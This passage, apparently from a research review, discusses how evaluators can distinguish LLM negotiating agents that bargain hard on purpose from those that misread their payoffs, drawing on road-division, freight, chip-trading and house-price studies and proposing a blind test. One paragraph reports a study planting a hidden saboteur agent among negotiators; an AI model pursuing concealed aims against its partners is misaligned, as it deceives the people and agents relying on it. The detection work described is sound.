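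Both changes could affect the buyer's calculations as well as its motive. Announcing a final offer may remind the buyer of a no-deal payoff it had forgotten, and a bonus may prompt it to recalculate the package's value. Researchers could check by asking discarded copies of the buyer in each version for the package's value and the no-deal payoff. If every copy answers 70 and 30, but only the buyers with a bonus or a final offer accept, the original refusals were probably deliberate.

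## Agents told to hold out: what deliberate hard bargaining looks like

The final-offer and bonus tests depend on assumptions about how a stubborn agent behaves. To check the tests, researchers need agents whose motives they already know, and the easiest way to get one is to tell an agent to bargain hard.

### Dividing a road

In *Sharing the Road*, Zhou, Chen and Li (autumn 2026) had two agents divide the width of a road, one representing self-driving cars and the other human drivers. Both ran on Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from 2025 that is old by December 2026. The prompt told an aggressive agent to get as much road as possible for its side, and a fair agent to seek a division fair to both.

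In each round, both agents wrote down a private target and then made a public claim. If the claims added up to 1 or less, each side got what it had claimed, and any unclaimed road went to nobody. If the total was still above 1 after five rounds, the software divided the whole road in proportion to each side's traffic. Every round of delay cut the payoffs by 10%, so a share settled in round five was worth $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$ of the same share in round one.

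Some pairs also received facts about traffic, including that human drivers need more space to drive safely. Each agreement rate below comes from 135 negotiations.

| Instructions | Agreement with traffic facts | Agreement without them | Average rounds with facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both aggressive | 31.9% | 29.6% | 3.77 |
| Only the human drivers' agent fair | 54.8% | 70.4% | 2.82 |
| Only the self-driving cars' agent fair | 83.7% | 85.9% | 1.77 |
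| Both fair | 99.3% | 100% | 1.10 |

The instructions clearly changed behaviour, but the second row shows that an evaluator could easily misjudge an agent's motive. The fair agent for human drivers agreed less often when it had the traffic facts. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it used the drivers' need for space to justify a larger claim. An agent that sincerely thinks a large share is fair can look like a hard bargainer, as can human negotiators who judge fairness in their own favour.

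The difference between the two middle rows is harder to interpret because the prompts differed. When only the human drivers' agent was fair, its opponent had instructions to seek road even if this harmed human drivers. The aggressive agent in the other row had milder instructions, only to reduce the other side's share.

Fair pairs also lost surplus. With the traffic facts, about 27% of their agreements left at least a fifth of the road unclaimed, compared with one of the 43 agreements between aggressive agents. But a first-round deal that leaves a fifth unclaimed is still worth more in total than a breakdown (0.80 versus 0.66).

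### A deadlock in which both sides moved

One negotiation between aggressive agents failed even though both changed their claims in every round. Self-driving cars made up seven-ninths of the traffic, so the fallback shares were 0.78 for them and 0.22 for human drivers. The human drivers' agent always moved second. The last column shows what that agent could have got, after the reduction for delay, by claiming exactly the road its opponent had left unclaimed.

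| Round | Self-driving cars' claim | Human drivers' claim | Human drivers' private target | Available to human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.180 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.203 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.219 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.230 |

Each round, one side gave up 0.05 and the other demanded 0.05 more, so their claims always added up to 1.15. Holding out was working for the human drivers' agent, because the amount it could get rose every round, even after the loss from delay.

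Then, in round five, it mistakenly claimed 0.50 and got the fallback, worth 0.146, when it could have claimed 0.35, worth 0.230 after the delay. It wrote in its private note that settling for 0.50 would avoid the worst fallback outcome, but claiming 0.50 against the other agent's 0.65 guaranteed the fallback. The other agent's last claim of 0.65 was also a mistake, because it would get 0.78 if the talks failed. Neither agent worked out its fallback share in its notes.

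The researchers had given an instruction to bargain hard, but the deadlock still ended in what look like two comprehension errors. That instruction explains the early demands much better than it explains the last move, and an evaluator who took it as the full explanation would miss the errors.

A bluffing negotiator usually asks for more than it wants, but this agent publicly claimed less than its private target in the first four rounds. That could help it reach a deal, but it would then have received only what it had claimed. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, a companion paper by Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) that appears to use the same 1,080 negotiations, suggests that claiming more than the target was uncommon. Across five frequent mismatches between an agent's public and private tone, the public claim exceeded the private target in only 0.8%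 to 8.6% of turns, and the two were usually identical.

The companion paper also found that in all 330 breakdowns, at least one agent raised its claim right after the other had criticised its position or pressed it to move. This happened in only 20 of the 750 successful negotiations. Some of this difference is expected, because raising a claim makes agreement harder and failed talks have more rounds in which it can happen. Still, these agents often escalated, whereas a textbook hard bargainer would stand firm.

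### Counting concessions

A simple measure of rigidity is the share of turns in which an agent concedes nothing. In the deadlock above, the human drivers' agent would score 100% and its opponent 0%, because the measure counts any concession, however small.

*LLM Rationalis?*, the 2025 study of house-price bargaining, describes its rigidity index in this way when it presents its results. Its formula measures something else. The researchers fit an S-shaped curve to each side's offers and calculate

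$$\text{CRI} = 1 - \frac{1.32}{|a|\,T},$$

where $T$ is the number of turns and $a$ describes how sharply the curve bends. The fast part of the curve lasts about $1.32/|a|$ turns. If an agent makes nearly all its concessions within 1.32 turns out of five, it scores 0.74. If it spreads them over 4.4 turns, it scores 0.12.

The score doesn't depend on the size of the concessions, so a seller that drops its price by $100 can get the same score as one that drops it by $10,000. An agent that never changes its offer has no meaningful score, because a flat line fits many values of $a$. An appendix gives a third version, which measures the time an agent spends conceding faster than a chosen fraction of its top speed.

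A high score doesn't show that a seller's hard line succeeded. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, scored 0.74 as a seller, slightly above the 0.72 for human sellers. Humans typically sold at $230,000, halfway between the two sides' limits. GPT-4o mini typically sold at $225,000, the lowest price it was allowed to accept, so the buyer got the entire surplus.

Counting refusals doesn't reveal the cause either. Suppose the seller of machine parts offers fast delivery, early payment and the North site, first at the high price and then at the middle price. The two packages are worth 60 and 70 points to the buyer, and both are acceptable because it gets 30 without a deal. A buyer holding out for 80 refuses both and concedes nothing. The buyer that has reversed its delivery row does the same, because it values the packages at only 10 and 20.

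*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* treats every refusal of an offer above an agent's no-deal payoff as strategic, which would misclassify the buyer with the reversed row. The assumption is more reasonable for the two models the paper studies most closely, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on, because neither accepted deals below its no-deal payoff in the basic version of the game. For GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning, the paper reports a rate of 67.8% for such invalid agreements. An agent that misreads its payoffs should sometimes accept bad deals as well as refuse good ones, so evaluators should count both. But an agent that refuses almost everything will accept few bad deals even if it misreads its payoffs.

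### Orders that produce different behaviour

Moving off an opening offer is equally weak evidence that an agent is willing to settle. Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, had models haggle over consumer products. They told some agents to keep proposing prices but never accept. DeepSeek V3.1 agents given this instruction still moved off their opening offer in 87% of negotiations, compared with 88% without it. GPT-4o did so in 63%, and Grok 3 in 70%. Claude Sonnet 4 never moved and ended the talks on its first turn. All four models are old as of December 2026.

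These researchers also tried a personality prompt that described the agent as very unkind, uncooperative and selfish. GPT-4o's agreement rate fell from 37% to 1%, although the model still moved off its opening offer in 90% of negotiations. With milder words, such as "direct" and "skeptical of consensus", 16% of negotiations ended in agreement, so some of the original effect came from the hostile wording. A researcher who wants an agent to bargain hard has to avoid making it hostile as well.

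Telling an agent to be firm may also fail to make it firm. In *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026) tested a program that buys trucking services. Its opponents included two versions of a "hardliner", one a script and the other a language model (GPT-OSS 20B) prompted to play the same character. The program reached a deal with the scripted hardliner in 4.4% of negotiations and with the prompted one in 52.9%. The gap is too large to be chance, even with only 45 negotiations against the script, but the two versions' rules for concessions weren't identical.

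An evaluator who labelled all the prompted agents as hard bargainers would therefore be using bad labels. The evaluator has to check both that an agent received the instruction and that it refuses offers it knows to be acceptable.

In *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), buyers told to be angry drew larger concessions from sellers but closed fewer deals, which is the trade-off a hard bargainer accepts. But a seller may improve its offer after a refusal whether the buyer was bluffing or had misread its own table, so the seller's reaction doesn't reveal why the buyer refused.

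### Offers worth making even if they often fail

A refused offer can also be a good one. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with language models and a specially written program in a game of trading coloured chips. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. Each player has a private value for each of the other colours, between $0.10 and $1.00 a chip. The players take turns proposing trades, with nine proposals in all.

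The program is a Bayesian agent, meaning it assigns probabilities to how much the others might value their chips and updates those probabilities after each response. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain and accepts any trade that benefits it.

Suppose a player values a red chip at $0.90 and can trade with one partner, whose value for red is equally likely to be anywhere in the range. If the player pays a price $p$ per red chip, its average gain is

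$$\frac{p - 0.10}{0.90} \times (0.90 - p),$$

the chance that the partner accepts times the profit. This is highest at $p = 0.50$, or one green chip for one red. The partner accepts only 44% of the time, but the average gain is 17.8 cents. Offering three green chips for two red raises the acceptance rate to 72% and cuts the average gain to 10.8 cents per red chip. In this example, a perfect calculator makes an offer that fails more often than it succeeds.

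In the full game, groups of Bayesian agents captured 74% to 80% of the highest possible surplus, depending on the number of colours. People and GPT-4o captured 54% to 69%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro captured 42% to 45%. Both language models are very old, dating from May 2024. The language models tended to make generous proposals, sometimes offering as many as five chips for one, and other copies of the same model usually accepted. But GPT-4o agents often gave away chips they needed for better trades later. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and their partners often refused.

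These are totals for whole groups, so the Bayesian agents weren't simply taking money from weaker opponents. But every group contained only one kind of player, so the agents made their tough offers to other Bayesian agents, which accepted any gain. People might have refused the same offers as unfair. The agents were also tough only when making offers, and never held out for more when they received one.

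Nguyen and colleagues' freight experiment shows that firmness can also help slightly against more difficult opponents. A script that conceded slowly reached agreement in 66.0% of negotiations and saved 72.2% of the price range in those deals, compared with 72.3% and 63.6% for a script that conceded quickly. If a failed negotiation counts as saving nothing, the firm script saved 47.7% of the range on average and the softer one 46.0%. The softer script does better if each failure costs the buyer more than about 27% of the range, for example because the goods arrive late.

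### Good trades that faultless bargainers miss

Suppose the partner in the chip example values red at $0.70. Both players would gain from trading at $0.80, but the partner refuses the offer of $0.50. If they have no further chance to trade, they lose $0.20 of surplus, even though the first player made the best offer it could with the information it had and the partner was right to refuse it.

More rounds or better rules can reduce this problem, but the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows that no rules can eliminate it without a subsidy when both sides' values are private and it is uncertain whether a profitable trade exists.

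The rules could remove the incentive to misstate a value by charging the buyer what the good is worth to the seller and paying the seller what it is worth to the buyer. If the good is worth $0.90 to the buyer and $0.70 to the seller, the buyer would pay $0.70 and the seller would receive $0.90. Neither could do better by lying, but a third party would have to supply the $0.20 difference, which is the whole gain from the trade.

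In the standard example, with values between 0 and 1, the best possible rules capture 84% of the gains. If the buyer can make only one take-it-or-leave-it offer and makes no mistakes, it bids half its value, and the pair captures 75%. Of the 25 points lost, no rules could recover 16, and the other 9 are lost because of the single-offer format.

The theorem concerns a seller who owns the good and a buyer who doesn't. Qian and colleagues cite a result of this kind to explain why players are unlikely to reach the maximum in the chip game, but their players start with equal numbers of chips. A player who might end up either buying or selling has less reason to misstate its value in one direction, and equal starting shares can make full efficiency possible even when values are private. We therefore can't use the theorem to determine how much of the Bayesian agents' missing 20% to 26% was unavoidable.

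### A blind test with planted causes

No experiment described so far plants both payoff errors and hard-line aims and then tests whether a judge who isn't told which is which can tell them apart. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* comes closest. It hid a saboteur among two hard bargainers and two more accommodating agents, and the honest agents rated the other agents after each game. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, they gave the saboteur the lowest rating in 74% to 98% of assessments, depending on the model and method, compared with about 25% expected from guessing. Hidden motives can evidently show in public behaviour, but these agents had up to 20 games to detect them, and none had a faulty payoff table.

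A test for negotiations like the machine-parts example could vary two things independently. Half the buyers would receive the correct table and half a table with the delivery row reversed, but the researchers would score everyone with the correct one. They would also tell half of each group that the seller usually gives way on price, and the rest that it rarely does. If the seller gives way nine times in ten, holding out for the low price earns an average of $0.9 \times 80 + 0.1 \times 30 = 75$ points, which is more than the 70 on offer. If it gives way one time in ten, holding out earns an average of only 35.

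| The seller gives way | Correct table | Delivery row reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely | Buyer should accept 70 | Buyer refuses because of the error |
| Usually | Buyer refuses to get 80 | Buyer refuses and may still do so after correction |

Giving the buyer a reason to hold out has an advantage over ordering it to, because an agent under orders may repeat them in its reasoning trace, which would make the judge's task too easy. The researchers would still have to confirm that each planted cause worked, by asking discarded copies of the buyer about the package's value and by making some of the offers final.

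Judges would then receive failed negotiations matched on points lost and number of concessions, so they couldn't rely on either. They would first see only the offers and messages, then the reasoning traces, and finally the results of the comprehension checks. This would show how much each kind of evidence improves the diagnosis. The set should also include failures between faultless bargainers with private values, to see whether the judges wrongly blame them.

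A reversed table only partly imitates a natural misreading, because the agent can't discover the error by rereading the table, as it might if it had misread a correct one. The researchers could also introduce other errors, for example by removing a row halfway through the talks to imitate forgetting.

Good results on an evenly balanced set could still be misleading. Suppose a method correctly identifies 90% of hard bargainers but also labels 20% of misreading agents as hard bargainers. Among 100 real failures, 10 from hard bargaining and 90 from misreading, it would flag 9 of the first group and 18 of the second, so two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.
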